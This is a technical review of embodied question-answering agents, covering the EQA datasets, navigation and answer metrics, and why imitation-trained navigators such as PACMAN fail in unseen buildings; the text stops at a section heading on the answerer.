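# Why embodied question-answering agents fail in unfamiliar buildings

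## The task, the agent and the measurements

Embodied question answering (EQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which an agent moves through a three-dimensional building, usually a simulated one, to gather the visual evidence it needs to answer a question. It combines two older problems, visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture it is given, and visual navigation, where a robot or a simulated body finds its way by camera. *Embodied Question Answering*, presented by Das, Datta and colleagues at a computer vision conference in 2018, named the task and introduced its first dataset. In the paper's running example, the agent starts somewhere in a house with no car in view and is asked "What color is the car?" It has to work out that cars are usually kept in garages, find the way there, look, and answer "orange".

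Researchers nearly always test these agents in unseen environments, meaning buildings that appear in no training episode, and the early agents did badly there. Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, blamed navigation. They argued that the agent hardly ever reaches a spot from which it could see the object, so its skill at answering hardly matters. Checking this requires separating failures to reach such a spot from failures to recognize or to reason, which depends on how the agents work and what their scores measure.

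### From question to answer

*Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the task with the question "What color is the fireplace?" The simulator puts the agent in a bedroom and gives it the text of the question and one color image from a camera at a fixed height. In the original setup, the agent then picks one of four actions: move forward by at most 25 centimeters, turn left or right by 9 degrees, or stop. The agent receives a new image after every movement. The shortest route to the fireplace leaves the bedroom, crosses a hall and enters the living room, and a good agent will stay close to that route. The agent should choose "stop" when the fireplace fills the view. It cannot move again after that, and the system picks one answer from a fixed list of colors, rooms and objects. The correct answer here is "brown".

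The original agent could take at most 100 actions. A full turn on the spot takes 40, so an agent that looks all the way around the bedroom before leaving has only 60 left. The system must answer when the actions run out, even if the agent has only reached the hall. If the question asks for a color, the answer will sometimes be right anyway.

The system is easier to understand as two parts. The navigator chooses the movements and when to stop. The answerer turns the question and the collected images into an answer.

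The navigator's job is hard because the agent cannot directly observe the facts that determine where each action leads. Wu and colleagues write the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such problems. The true state is a triple (x, y, α), the agent's position on the floor and the angle it faces, and a rule P(s′|s, a) gives the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent receives only the image that the camera produces in state s. Two stretches of white wall at opposite ends of a house can produce much the same image, so the agent needs memory to know that it has already tried a corridor.

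The restriction applies only at test time. During training, the simulator supplies the agent's location, the depth and object label of every pixel, and the shortest path to the target. In the test house, the original agent has no floor plan, coordinates, path-planning algorithm or preliminary tour. A classical robot would first build a map from its camera images and then plan a route on it, whereas the first EQA agents had to choose movements directly from pixels. The question names an object, and sometimes its room, but gives no directions, so the agent must rely on what it has learned about houses in general.

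### PACMAN, the first agent

The agent Das and colleagues built for their dataset is called PACMAN, after its planner-controller navigator. The same design appears as ACT in a 2017 preprint of *Embodied Question Answering*.

A small convolutional network, the encoder, reduces each 224 × 224-pixel image to a fixed-size code. Das and colleagues had trained it beforehand on 100,000 rendered views to reproduce the image, name the kind of object at every pixel, and estimate the distance to every pixel. They then removed the parts that produced those outputs and kept the encoder.

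The navigator and the answerer each encode the question with a separate LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of earlier items. The encoders are separate because the two tasks depend on different words. For the question "What color is the chair in the kitchen?", navigation requires "kitchen" but not "color", while answering requires "color" but not "kitchen" once the agent is there.

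Next comes the planner, also an LSTM, which picks the action. At its step t it combines the current image I, the question code Q, its own previous action and its memory h:

a(t), h(t) = PLNR( h(t−1), I(t), Q, a(t−1) )

The controller, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, decides how many times to repeat the planner's chosen action. It takes the planner's memory, the chosen action and the newest image as input, and outputs 1 to repeat the action or 0 to return control to the planner. Control returns automatically after five repetitions, so the planner may need to make as few as four decisions to move twenty steps straight forward. This helps training, because a network that learns from the outcome of a series of decisions learns more easily when the series is short.

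When the planner chooses "stop" or the actions run out, the answerer takes over, using only the last five frames. For each frame, it computes a dot product between the image code and the question code, which is large when the two match, and converts the five results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the five image codes, each multiplied by its weight, joins the sum to the question code, and produces a probability for each of 172 possible answers. Earlier frames have no direct influence on the answer.

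Training had two stages. In the first, Das and colleagues trained the navigator and the answerer independently on expert routes, the shortest paths from the start to the queried object, as computed by the simulator. The navigator learned by behavior cloning, predicting the expert's next action from the history of the expert route so far. In the first of fifteen passes through the data, it started 10 steps from the object, and each later pass moved the start back another 10 steps. The answerer learned to predict the correct answer from the question and the frames along the expert route, so it never saw frames from routes the navigator had chosen.

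In the second stage they froze the answerer and trained only the navigator, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). The navigator earned 5 points if it chose to stop and the answerer then answered correctly, and no points for any other ending. Each forward step also earned 0.005 times the distance it cut from the remaining walk, while turning didn't affect the reward. They again moved the starting points gradually farther from the target.

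### Three sets of questions

EQA v1, the dataset that came with PACMAN, uses synthetic houses that people designed with an online interior-design tool. A simulator called House3D lets an agent move through them. Das and colleagues kept houses that three annotators all judged realistic, with an internal area of 300 to 800 square meters and at least one kitchen, living room, dining room and bedroom. The original version has 4,246 training questions in 643 houses, 506 validation questions in 67 and 529 test questions in 57, and no house appears in more than one group.

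A program wrote the questions from templates. They ask which room an object is in, what color it is, what color it is in a named room, or (in under 3% of cases) what is on, above, below or next to it. Each has a single target object, so an expert route has one place to end, which it would not for a question like "How many bedrooms are there?" The program also discarded questions that were too easy to guess. If refrigerators are in kitchens in almost every house, asking where the refrigerator is tests only memory. For each question, the program computed the normalized entropy of the answers across houses, which runs from 0 when the answer is always the same to 1 when all answers are equally common, and dropped the question if the value was below 0.5.

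Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*, moved the task into scans of real homes. Their dataset, MP3D-EQA, has 1,136 questions in 83 homes, with 57 homes for training, 10 for validation and 16 for testing. The question templates are much the same as in EQA v1, without those about which objects are next to each other. The scans had no color labels, so five crowd workers per object chose its color from a list of 24. The dataset is small, with only 239 test questions, and the scans have holes and discolored patches. In EQA v1, a question about the chair in the kitchen requires the house to have one kitchen and one such chair, whereas MP3D-EQA requires only that the combination be unique, so the wording gives the navigator less information.

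Wijmans and colleagues also point out that a "new house" means something different in each dataset. In EQA v1, the test houses are new arrangements of familiar objects. The collection they come from holds about 5 million placed objects but only 2,644 distinct ones, so each appears nearly 1,900 times on average. An agent in a test house has therefore very probably seen the same model of sofa before, even though the floor plan is new. In MP3D-EQA, the layout, furniture, surfaces and light are all new. A bad result on MP3D-EQA can therefore come as easily from failing to recognize the object as from failing to find it. EQA v1 removes much of that ambiguity, but a familiar sofa can still be hard to recognize from an odd angle.

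By 2024 interest had shifted to large pretrained models that can reply in free text, and a fixed list of answers no longer suited them. For *OpenEQA*, Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues had people write the questions. Annotators watched a video tour of a real place, imagined themselves as users of a home robot or smart glasses, and asked such things as how to cool down a room. Two other people then checked each question. The dataset has 1,636 questions from more than 180 places. All of them can be used in the episodic-memory setting, where the model answers from a recorded tour without navigating. An active setting, available for 557 questions, also tests navigation, because the agent starts at a given point in a scanned home and must explore for itself.

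Free-text answers need a marker, since "two microwaves" and "a pair of microwave ovens" should count as the same. Majumdar and colleagues use a language model, and call the resulting score LLM-Match. The model compares the agent's answer with the human one and gives a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The overall score is

C = (1/N) Σ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%

so a mark of 5 contributes 100%, a 3 contributes 50% and a 1 contributes nothing. A score of 50% can mean that half the answers were right or that all of them were half right. As a stand-in for human judgement the method holds up well. On 300 sampled questions its marks had a rank correlation of 0.909 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another at 0.91 to 0.93. This was with GPT-4 as the marker; with GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 the correlation fell below 0.7.

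When an agent declines to answer, Majumdar and colleagues substitute the guess of a language model that has seen no images. Some of their agents declined up to 55% of the time, so a good part of those agents' published baseline scores reflects general knowledge about homes. Later papers do not always use the full set of questions. *Prune-Then-Plan* (2025), which still uses the active setting and LLM-Match, tests on 184 of the questions and uses others to calibrate its method.

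### Distance, accuracy and efficiency

The basic navigation scores use the distance to the target along the shortest walkable path. Suppose an agent starts 10 meters from the fireplace, comes within 2 meters of it, wanders on and stops 4 meters away. Its final distance, dT, is 4 meters, and its minimum distance, dmin, is 2 meters. Its distance progress, dΔ, is the starting distance minus the final distance, or 6 meters. A negative dΔ means that the agent ended farther away than it began. (*Neural Modular Control* defines dΔ with the sign reversed in its text, but its results table follows the usual convention.) A large gap between dT and dmin indicates that the agent found the place but failed to stop there.

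None of these measures shows whether the object was in view. An agent can stop half a meter from the fireplace, facing away from it, and score almost perfectly. Wijmans and colleagues therefore added a measure of how well the object's outline overlaps a box in the middle of the picture. They take the best overlap from the last few frames and divide it by the best that any viewpoint could give. This measure is more relevant than any distance to the claim that agents fail because they never get to see the object, but few papers report it.

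Answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the agent's top choice is correct. The original PACMAN paper reports mean rank instead, the average position of the correct answer when the system's candidate answers are ranked from most to least probable. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect.

Success rate is the share of episodes that meet some stated condition, and the condition varies. In *Neural Modular Control*, for instance, the part of the agent that searches for an object succeeds if it stops within 0.75 meters of it. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also takes account of detours:

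SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if not, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. For example, an agent might attempt three episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 meters. It succeeds in the first after walking 10 meters, succeeds in the second after walking 20, and fails in the third. Its success rate is 67%, but its SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%.

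OpenEQA's efficiency score replaces Sᵢ with the LLM-Match score, (σᵢ − 1)/4, and counts time steps instead of meters. Its lᵢ comes from a scripted tour of the home, which is not the shortest way to the answer. Majumdar and colleagues say this makes scores above 100% possible in theory, but their printed formula rules them out because lᵢ/max(pᵢ, lᵢ) can never exceed 1. Instead, any agent at least as quick as the tour gets full marks for speed.

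### Why scores from different papers rarely line up

Most of the older papers vary the difficulty by starting the agent 10, 30 or 50 actions from the target, and label these conditions T-10, T-30 and T-50. The simulator picks a random starting point, moves the agent along the expert route until that many actions remain, and hands over control, so the agent is often already facing the right way. The labels count actions, including turns, and the distance in meters depends on the dataset and the implementation.

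| Paper | Dataset | T-10 | T-30 | T-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, *Neural Modular Control* | EQA v1 | 1.15 m | 4.87 m | 9.64 m |
| Wu and colleagues | EQA v1 | 0.94 m | 5.39 m | 11.01 m |
| Wijmans and colleagues | MP3D-EQA | 0.35 m | 1.89 m | 3.54 m |

Since dΔ cannot exceed the starting distance, the same value can be respectable in one setup and poor in another. Progress of 1.5 meters at T-50 covers 42% of the way in MP3D-EQA and 14% in the setup of Wu and colleagues. Starting distances differ even between the two papers on EQA v1. Wu and colleagues list their own progress, measured from 11.01 meters, beside PACMAN figures that *Neural Modular Control* measured from 9.64 meters. They also give the forward step as half a meter, twice the original maximum. The original PACMAN paper states no starting distances. Adding PACMAN's final distance to its progress gives a starting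 distance of about 2.9 meters at T-50, but the same table lists 4.86 meters of progress for the perfect route, which should also equal the starting distance.

EQA v1 changed after publication. The changelog of the official code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *EmbodiedQA* page, records that questions were added and that answers to the color questions became names such as "brown" instead of hexadecimal color codes. A later entry records that the expert routes were replaced because some were inaccurate. The test set grew from 529 questions to 905 by the count in *Neural Modular Control*, or 933 by that of Wu and colleagues, who also count 191 possible answers, up from 172. Scores in the 2018 PACMAN paper therefore come from a different test than later scores on EQA v1. To compare against PACMAN, *Neural Modular Control* reran its public code on the new data and got different numbers from the published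 ones.

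## How whole agents perform in houses they have not seen

When Das and colleagues introduced the task, they ran PACMAN and four simpler navigators in the EQA v1 test houses. On average, each of the four simpler navigators finished farther from the object than it started. PACMAN did only slightly better. These agents, like the others researchers tested in 2018 and 2019, were small networks, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform.

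### Progress in the first test houses

Two of the simpler navigators were reactive. They chose each action from only the last five frames and had no "stop" action, so they always took all 100 actions. The other two had an LSTM for memory and could stop. Das and colleagues trained each design once with the question and once without it. They also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to steer the same simulated body on part of the test set.

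| Navigator | Progress from T-10 | Progress from T-50 | Closest approach from T-50 | Final distance from T-50 | Ended in the right room from T-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, no question | −1.44 m | −0.31 m | 1.82 m | 3.14 m | 47% |
| Reactive, with question | −0.94 m | −0.06 m | 1.96 m | 2.89 m | 45% |
| LSTM, no question | −1.10 m | −0.07 m | 2.05 m | 2.90 m | 44% |
| LSTM, with question | −0.48 m | −0.06 m | 1.91 m | 2.89 m | 45% |
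| PACMAN, imitation only | 0.16 m | 0.12 m | 2.63 m | 2.74 m | 45% |
| PACMAN, after reinforcement learning | −1.05 m | 0.01 m | 1.94 m | 2.86 m | 45% |
| People | 0.44 m | 2.85 m | 0.33 m | 0.81 m | 86% |

From the T-50 start, the imitation-only PACMAN ended 0.12 meters closer to the target, or 4% of its starting distance of about 2.9 meters. People started somewhat farther away and ended 2.85 meters closer. They stopped an average of 0.81 meters from the target for all three starting distances. So the camera images contained enough information to find the objects, at least for people with a lifetime of experience in houses.

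The negative numbers at T-10 are weaker evidence of poor navigation than the T-50 results, because the agents started only about 0.6 meters from the target. A reactive navigator that has to keep moving for 100 actions is almost certain to end up farther away than that. The reactive navigator that was not given the question passed within 0.29 meters of the target and finished 2.09 meters from it.

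PACMAN's lead is also less impressive than it looks. Its closest approach from T-50 averaged 2.63 meters, the worst of any navigator and only 0.23 meters nearer than its starting point, which is less than one forward step. It selected the stop action in every episode, and it seems to have finished closest mainly because it had not moved far away.

### Overshooting

PACMAN explored more after reinforcement learning. Starting from T-50, it came within 1.94 meters of the target, compared with 2.63 before, but still finished 2.86 meters away. From T-10, it came within 0.24 meters but finished 1.67 meters away, more than a meter farther from the target than it had started. Das and colleagues call this overshooting. The tuned agent stopped on its own in only 32% of episodes from T-10 and T-30, and 24% from T-50. In the rest, it kept moving until it reached the action limit.

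This agent came closest to the target and entered the target's room most often from T-10 and T-30. From T-50, the question-aware LSTM navigator, which had no reinforcement learning, did better on both measures, so Das and colleagues' claim that this agent was best on both does not hold from every starting point.

The reward gave the agent little reason to stay near the object. Walking 1.4 meters past it lowered the reward by about 0.007 points, compared with 5 points for a correct answer, and extra actions carried no penalty. Das and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty for every action. They also argue that overshooting did not hurt the answers, because the answerer can pick out the useful images among the last five, but the distances make that doubtful. Moving 1.43 meters away, the average from T-10, takes at least six forward steps, so the closest view would typically no longer be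 among the five images. The mean rank of the correct answer did improve for starts at T-30, from 3.13 to 2.99, but it barely changed for the other two starts.

Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of overshooting. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained PACMAN by imitation alone on the enlarged version of EQA v1. From T-30, their agent on average came within 2.43 meters of the target but finished 4.17 meters away, and from T-50 it came within 6.45 meters but finished 8.83 meters away. In scanned homes, Wijmans and colleagues found that navigators with memory and a camera stopped less often and overshot more than blind ones with memory. They suspect that a blind navigator simply learns to count its steps, while one with a camera learns a more complicated stopping rule that works poorly after the agent makes a mistake.

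Where an agent should stop also depends on the answerer. In the 2017 preprint, Das and colleagues gave the answerer the last five frames from routes people had steered. The correct answer's mean rank was 3.51, worse than the 3.26 for frames from the shortest routes. People tended to stop as soon as they could tell the answer, often with a cluttered view, while the shortest routes usually ended with the object filling most of the picture. Because the answerer had trained only on the shortest routes, a navigator could stop in a sensible place and still get a worse answer.

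### Longer walks

The enlarged EQA v1 has longer starting distances, which makes the effect of distance easier to see. In *Neural Modular Control*, Das and colleagues compared PACMAN with a new agent, NMC, that breaks a route into subgoals such as "find the living room". Wu and colleagues later added their own plain LSTM navigator. Each cell below gives the distance remaining when the agent stopped, then its answer accuracy.

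| Agent | T-10 | T-30 | T-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, imitation only | 1.19 m, 48.5% | 4.25 m, 40.6% | 8.12 m, 39.9% |
| PACMAN, after reinforcement learning | 1.05 m, 50.2% | 4.22 m, 42.3% | 8.13 m, 40.8% |
| NMC, after reinforcement learning | 1.06 m, 53.6% | 3.72 m, 46.2% | 7.94 m, 44.3% |
| LSTM of Wu and colleagues | 0.71 m, 52.9% | 3.91 m, 48.0% | 8.65 m, 47.3% |

The starting distances in the last row differ slightly from the others, but the pattern is the same. From T-50, every agent covered between 16% and 21% of the way and stopped about 8 meters short. In most houses, that leaves the agent in another room or at the far end of a large one. This is the main support for Wu and colleagues' claim that the agent hardly ever sees the object.

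Accuracy falls by 5 to 8 points between T-10 and T-30, but by less than 2 points between T-30 and T-50, although the remaining distance roughly doubles. An agent that mostly guesses from T-30 onward would produce this pattern, because guesses do not get worse with distance. Wu and colleagues show one such case, in which PACMAN answers correctly while still far from the object.

The T-10 results fit their diagnosis less well. These agents began about a meter from the object, and Wu and colleagues note that an agent that close can often see it without moving. The agents still got about half the answers wrong. Some may have turned away or walked off, but poor answering is at least as plausible an explanation.

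Scores for whole agents show that they fail in unseen houses, and fail more as the distance to the target grows, but not why. If the question is about a car's color, a wrong answer counts the same whether the agent never found the car, found it and walked past, or looked straight at it and misjudged the color. Papers reporting EQA v1 results also rarely give a score for houses from the training set, so a navigator that covers 16% of the way in a new house might do no better in one it trained in. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity requires the same agent's scores in both kinds of house, and those come mostly from related tasks.

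### The same agent in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson and colleagues (2017) compared agents' performance in seen and unseen homes using a task called Room-to-Room. The agent must follow written directions, averaging 29 words, through a scanned home. It starts at least 5 meters from the goal and succeeds if it chooses to stop within 3 meters of it. They used 61 homes for training, held back some of the directions for those homes as a "seen" test, and used another 11 homes for the "unseen" test.

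They trained the agent in two ways. Teacher forcing is behavior cloning, as in PACMAN's first training stage, so the network follows only the expert route during training. In student forcing, the simulator carries out an action drawn from the network's own predictions, and the network learns which action would lead from there toward the goal.

Thomason and colleagues added a smaller task, THOR-Nav, in which the agent starts at a random point in a simulated kitchen and must approach the fridge, the microwave or the garbage can, depending on the question. They trained the agent with teacher forcing. They took the questions from a dataset by Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), who in *IQA* studied a task similar to EQA. In that task the agent can also open things, such as a fridge to check for lettuce. The dataset has 25 training kitchens and 5 test kitchens. For the "seen" test, Gordon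 and colleagues rearranged the movable objects in the training kitchens.

| Task and measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Chance, familiar / unfamiliar | Share of the lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room, teacher forcing, success | 27.1% | 19.6% | 15.9% / 16.3% | 71% |
| Room-to-Room, student forcing, success | 38.6% | 21.8% | 15.9% / 16.3% | 76% |
| THOR-Nav, success | 77.7% | 18.1% | 2.2% / 1.5% | 78% |
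| IQA, "is there a ...?", accuracy | 73.7% | 68.5% | 50% / 50% | 22% |
| IQA, counting, accuracy | 36.3% | 30.4% | 25% / 25% | 52% |
| IQA, "is there a ... in the ...?", accuracy | 60.7% | 58.7% | 50% / 50% | 19% |

The last column corrects for chance, because an agent can get half of IQA's yes-or-no questions right by guessing. For the navigation tasks, chance is the score of an agent that moves at random. The Room-to-Room and THOR-Nav agents lost between 71% and 78% of their above-chance performance in new buildings.

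The drop on THOR-Nav is the most striking because the task is so easy. The agent has only one room to search, a kitchen no more than 5 meters across. Thomason and colleagues also gave the network the correct object label for every pixel, in both training and new kitchens, so it did not need to recognize an unfamiliar fridge by its appearance. Its score still fell from 77.7% in the training kitchens to 18.1% in new ones. This is good evidence of a navigation failure separate from recognition, although the network also received the ordinary camera image and may have tied its movements to details of the training kitchens.

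Results from Room-to-Room hint at a similar problem. Student forcing raised success by 11.5 points in familiar homes but only 2.2 points in new ones. During training, scores kept rising in familiar homes but soon leveled off in new ones. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the network's links between words and images may be specific to the training homes. A later study of the same task, *Are You Looking?* (2019), found an agent that did better in new homes without visual input than with it.

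Anderson and colleagues also checked how often agents failed because they stopped in the wrong place, by counting an episode as a success if the agent came within 3 meters of the goal at any point. With student forcing, this raised the success rate to 52.9% in familiar homes but only to 28.4% in new ones. In most of the new-home episodes, the agent never came that close, so they would have failed even with a perfect stopping rule.

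Agents trained in House3D, the simulator behind EQA v1, showed the same kind of gap. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, trained agents in 20 of its houses to find a named type of room, such as a kitchen. With ordinary color images, the agents did far worse in 50 new houses than in the training houses. One design fitted the training houses much better than a simpler one but did worse in the new houses. The House3D team attributed this to agents learning to follow accidental color patterns. For instance, a network could learn to head for a certain shade of wall because it led to the kitchen in several training houses.

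### An agent with a smaller gap

The IQA agent lost only 2 to 6 percentage points in new kitchens. Unlike PACMAN, it fills in a map as it moves, marking the objects it has detected and the floor it predicts is free. One network picks a nearby destination, and A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, computes the route on the map. The learned part of the low-level navigation therefore has to predict which patches of floor are free, rather than choose every turn and step from pixels. Gordon and colleagues expected such a map to carry over to new rooms, and they contrast it with networks trained end to end.

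The comparison with THOR-Nav supports them, since both tasks take place in the same simulated kitchens, but it isn't a clean experiment because one task scores answers, the other scores arrival, and there are only five test kitchens. The IQA agent also took between 318 and 926 steps per question on average in new kitchens, whereas people needed between 43 and 82. With that many steps in a single room, it could make up for a poor choice of direction by looking nearly everywhere, which an EQA agent with 100 actions and a whole house to search cannot do.

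Better recognition did not close the gap between familiar and new kitchens. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the agent's object detector with perfect detections, accuracy on the "is there a ...?" questions rose to 94.0% in familiar kitchens and 86.6% in new ones, but the gap grew from 5.2 to 7.4 points. Counting remained the hardest task, at 42.4% and 35.3% respectively. It requires the agent to search the whole room and reliably remember what it has already counted, so an error in either could account for the loss.

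Later agents did much better in unseen homes, at least when they had directions to follow. On the Room-to-Room test homes, which are all new to the agent, Anderson and colleagues' student-forcing agent scored 20.4%, and people scored 86.4%. The agent in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics* (2023) scored 72%.

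## Why learning from perfect routes breaks down in a new house

During behavior cloning, the simulator moved PACMAN along the expert route whatever action the network chose. A wrong choice lowered the training score a little but didn't change where the agent went. In a test house, the agent moves according to its own choices, so a mistake can take it off the expert route. If the expert would have turned left at the bedroom door and the agent walks straight on, the next image shows a patch of wall from half a meter away, and none of the training examples covers what to do there.

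### How mistakes compound

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same source and don't depend on one another. An imitating agent breaks this assumption because its actions determine what it sees next, as Ross and Bagnell pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They also proved that if each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Here T is the number of steps in a route, and ε is the chance that the agent's action differs from the expert's, measured only in places the expert visits.

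The square arises because the agent has T opportunities to make its first mistake, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. Doubling the length of a route therefore doubles both the opportunities for a first mistake and the number of steps that mistake can affect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that total error does grow this fast in some tasks.

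They also proved a better bound for an agent whose error rate ε is low in the places it reaches by itself. This bound also assumes that a wrong action would add at most u to the total cost if the expert took over right afterwards. The agent's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the route's length T. The proof replaces the agent with the expert one step at a time, starting from the end of the route. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the two would have acted differently at that step.

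Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to lower the error rate in those places. The current agent walks its own route, the expert labels every state along it with the correct action, and the agent retrains on all the data collected so far. This cycle repeats many times.

The table compares an agent that recovers from each error at once with one that never recovers, assuming an independent 2% chance of error at each step.

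| Steps | Chance of no error | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 55% | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 36% | 1.0 | 18.8 |

Making the route five times as long produces five times as many wrong steps if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and about 18 times as many if it can't. The T²ε bound is looser still, since it allows every step of a 50-step route to be wrong.

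How well an expert could recover in a house depends on the mistake. A 9-degree turn in the wrong direction takes one action to undo. Walking through the wrong door takes many more, because PACMAN cannot step backward and needs 20 turns just to face the other way. Stopping too early cannot be undone, because the agent cannot move again. For that mistake, u can be as large as the rest of the route, and the linear bound loses its advantage.

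In *DAgger Diffusion Navigation*, Shi, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to follow written directions through scanned homes in small steps, about 55 per route. They trained a separate model for each of three scenes and tested each model in the scene it was trained on. Trained on expert routes alone, the agent stopped within 3 meters of the goal on 21.0% of routes and collided with something 238 times per route. After five rounds of DAgger, it succeeded on 83.3% of routes, with 14 collisions per route.

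DAgger also adds training data, which could explain part of the gain. But letting the agent choose more of its own moves during the DAgger rounds helped, as the theory predicts. Success was 63.8% when the expert chose three quarters of the moves and 83.3% when it chose a tenth. The test was small, though, and the published percentages suggest only 15 to 21 routes per scene.

The older EQA v1 scores fit the theory less well. *Neural Modular Control* reports that PACMAN, trained only by imitation, covered 13% of the distance to the target from T-30 and 16% from T-50, but ended slightly farther away than it began from T-10. If the main problem were rare mistakes that snowball, it should have done best on the shortest routes. Bad stopping may partly explain the result, since it matters most when the target is a meter away. The scores are also consistent with an agent that errs often from the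 first steps.

### What the new house adds

Errors can compound even in a familiar building. The cloned agent of Shi and colleagues failed in the scene it had trained in, sometimes even on its training routes. A new building makes this worse by raising the error rate. The ε in the T²ε bound is the error rate on expert routes in the test house, so a low error rate in the training houses doesn't guarantee a low ε in a new one. If unfamiliar rooms raise ε from 2% to 5%, the chance of 50 steps without an error falls from 36% to 8%.

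Later theory helps to explain a more basic problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do much better than the T² bound suggests. The gap between its performance and the expert's can grow only linearly with the length of the route if training uses the logarithmic loss, the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the network uses the same parameters at every step. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for labels during training cannot improve on this. PACMAN's training roughly fits all three conditions, but the result also assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy.

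The simulator computes the expert route from a complete map, but the agent has only camera images. Suppose a bedroom has two doors and the fireplace is beyond the left one. The expert always goes left, but the image of the two doors doesn't show which one leads to the fireplace. A large enough network can memorize the correct door in a training house, but in a test house it can at best guess from what houses are usually like.

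Theorists call this misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), in its summary of recent theory, reports that errors also start compounding again under misspecification. One of the papers it draws on, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), looks for ways to limit this compounding without collecting more data.

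An agent looking for a fireplace without a map should glance into a room and turn back if there isn't one. The expert has a map and never needs to do this, so expert routes contain no examples of searching. Wijmans and colleagues made this point about their own cloned navigators, which never saw mistakes or exploration in training and so had no chance to learn to correct mistakes or explore. DAgger would help only partly. Its labels would give turning around as the correct action for an agent at the wrong door, but they would still come from a map, and the agent's view might contain no sign that the door was wrong.

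Results from new buildings suggest that this limit matters. In *NaVid*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a direction-following agent on 320,000 steps from expert routes and 180,000 from routes taken by an earlier version of the agent, all in the same 61 homes. In unseen homes, the agent succeeded on 37.4% of routes, compared with 34.2% without the data from its own routes. Leaving out the general, non-navigation training data reduced success much more, to 24.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small benefit of the extra routes to the lack of variety in the training homes and directions.

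The gain was 3 points in new homes, whereas Shi and colleagues found a gain of 62 points in familiar ones. The agents and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect this contrast if practice at recovering corrects drift without making new buildings familiar.

According to *DA-Nav* (2026), most vision-based navigation policies still use behavior cloning on expert-only routes, and DAgger is hard to scale to large models because it needs a resource-intensive simulator running during training. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that for agents that follow directions, a correction can contradict the text. For example, an instruction to turn left at the sofa no longer makes sense once the agent has walked past it. EQA mostly avoids this conflict because its questions don't prescribe a route.

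### Copying the last action

A cloned navigator can also score well in training without learning much about where to go. Expert routes are mostly repeated actions, such as ten steps forward followed by six turns to the left. In MP3D-EQA, Wijmans and colleagues found that the expert changes action only about once in 5.7 steps. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action is therefore right about 82% of the time, but it is wrong every time the action changes. To counter this, Wijmans and colleagues gave those changes more weight in training.

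The shortcut of repeating the previous action works during training because that action comes from the expert. When the expert begins a turn, the copying policy gets that one step wrong, but it then receives "turn left" as the previous action and gets the next step right. In a test house, the previous action is the agent's own, so an agent that starts by walking forward keeps walking forward until it hits something. A 30-step route contains about five changes of action, and a pure copier makes none of them.

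Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, name two conditions for the copycat problem: the expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the agent must be able to recover past actions from its inputs. PACMAN meets the second condition because its planner receives the previous action as an input. Even without that input, two successive images would be enough to recover the action, since a sideways shift in the view reveals a turn.

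Wen and colleagues tested the idea on six simulated robot-control tasks by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the network predicted the cloned policies' actions more accurately than the expert's. The policies whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the least reward. Some cloned policies for a running robot never started moving.

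Ordinary validation doesn't catch this breakdown. Wen and colleagues point out that giving a policy more past frames can improve its predictions on expert routes it hasn't trained on but worsen its performance when it acts for itself. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) had found more generally, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, that extra information can hurt an imitator if it includes a cue that correlates with the expert's choice but doesn't cause it.

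None of these older experiments involved question answering, but the problem persists. In *BPP* (2026), robot policies with access to past frames relied less on such accidental cues when they had to predict 50 future actions at once, where repeating the last action works poorly, than when they had to predict 10.

The shortcut of relying on the previous action probably does more harm in new houses, although nobody has measured this for EQA. In a training house, the network can learn that a particular bookcase comes just before a left turn. If it recognizes no such cue in a new house, the previous action may be the strongest evidence it has left.

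### An answerer trained on the wrong frames

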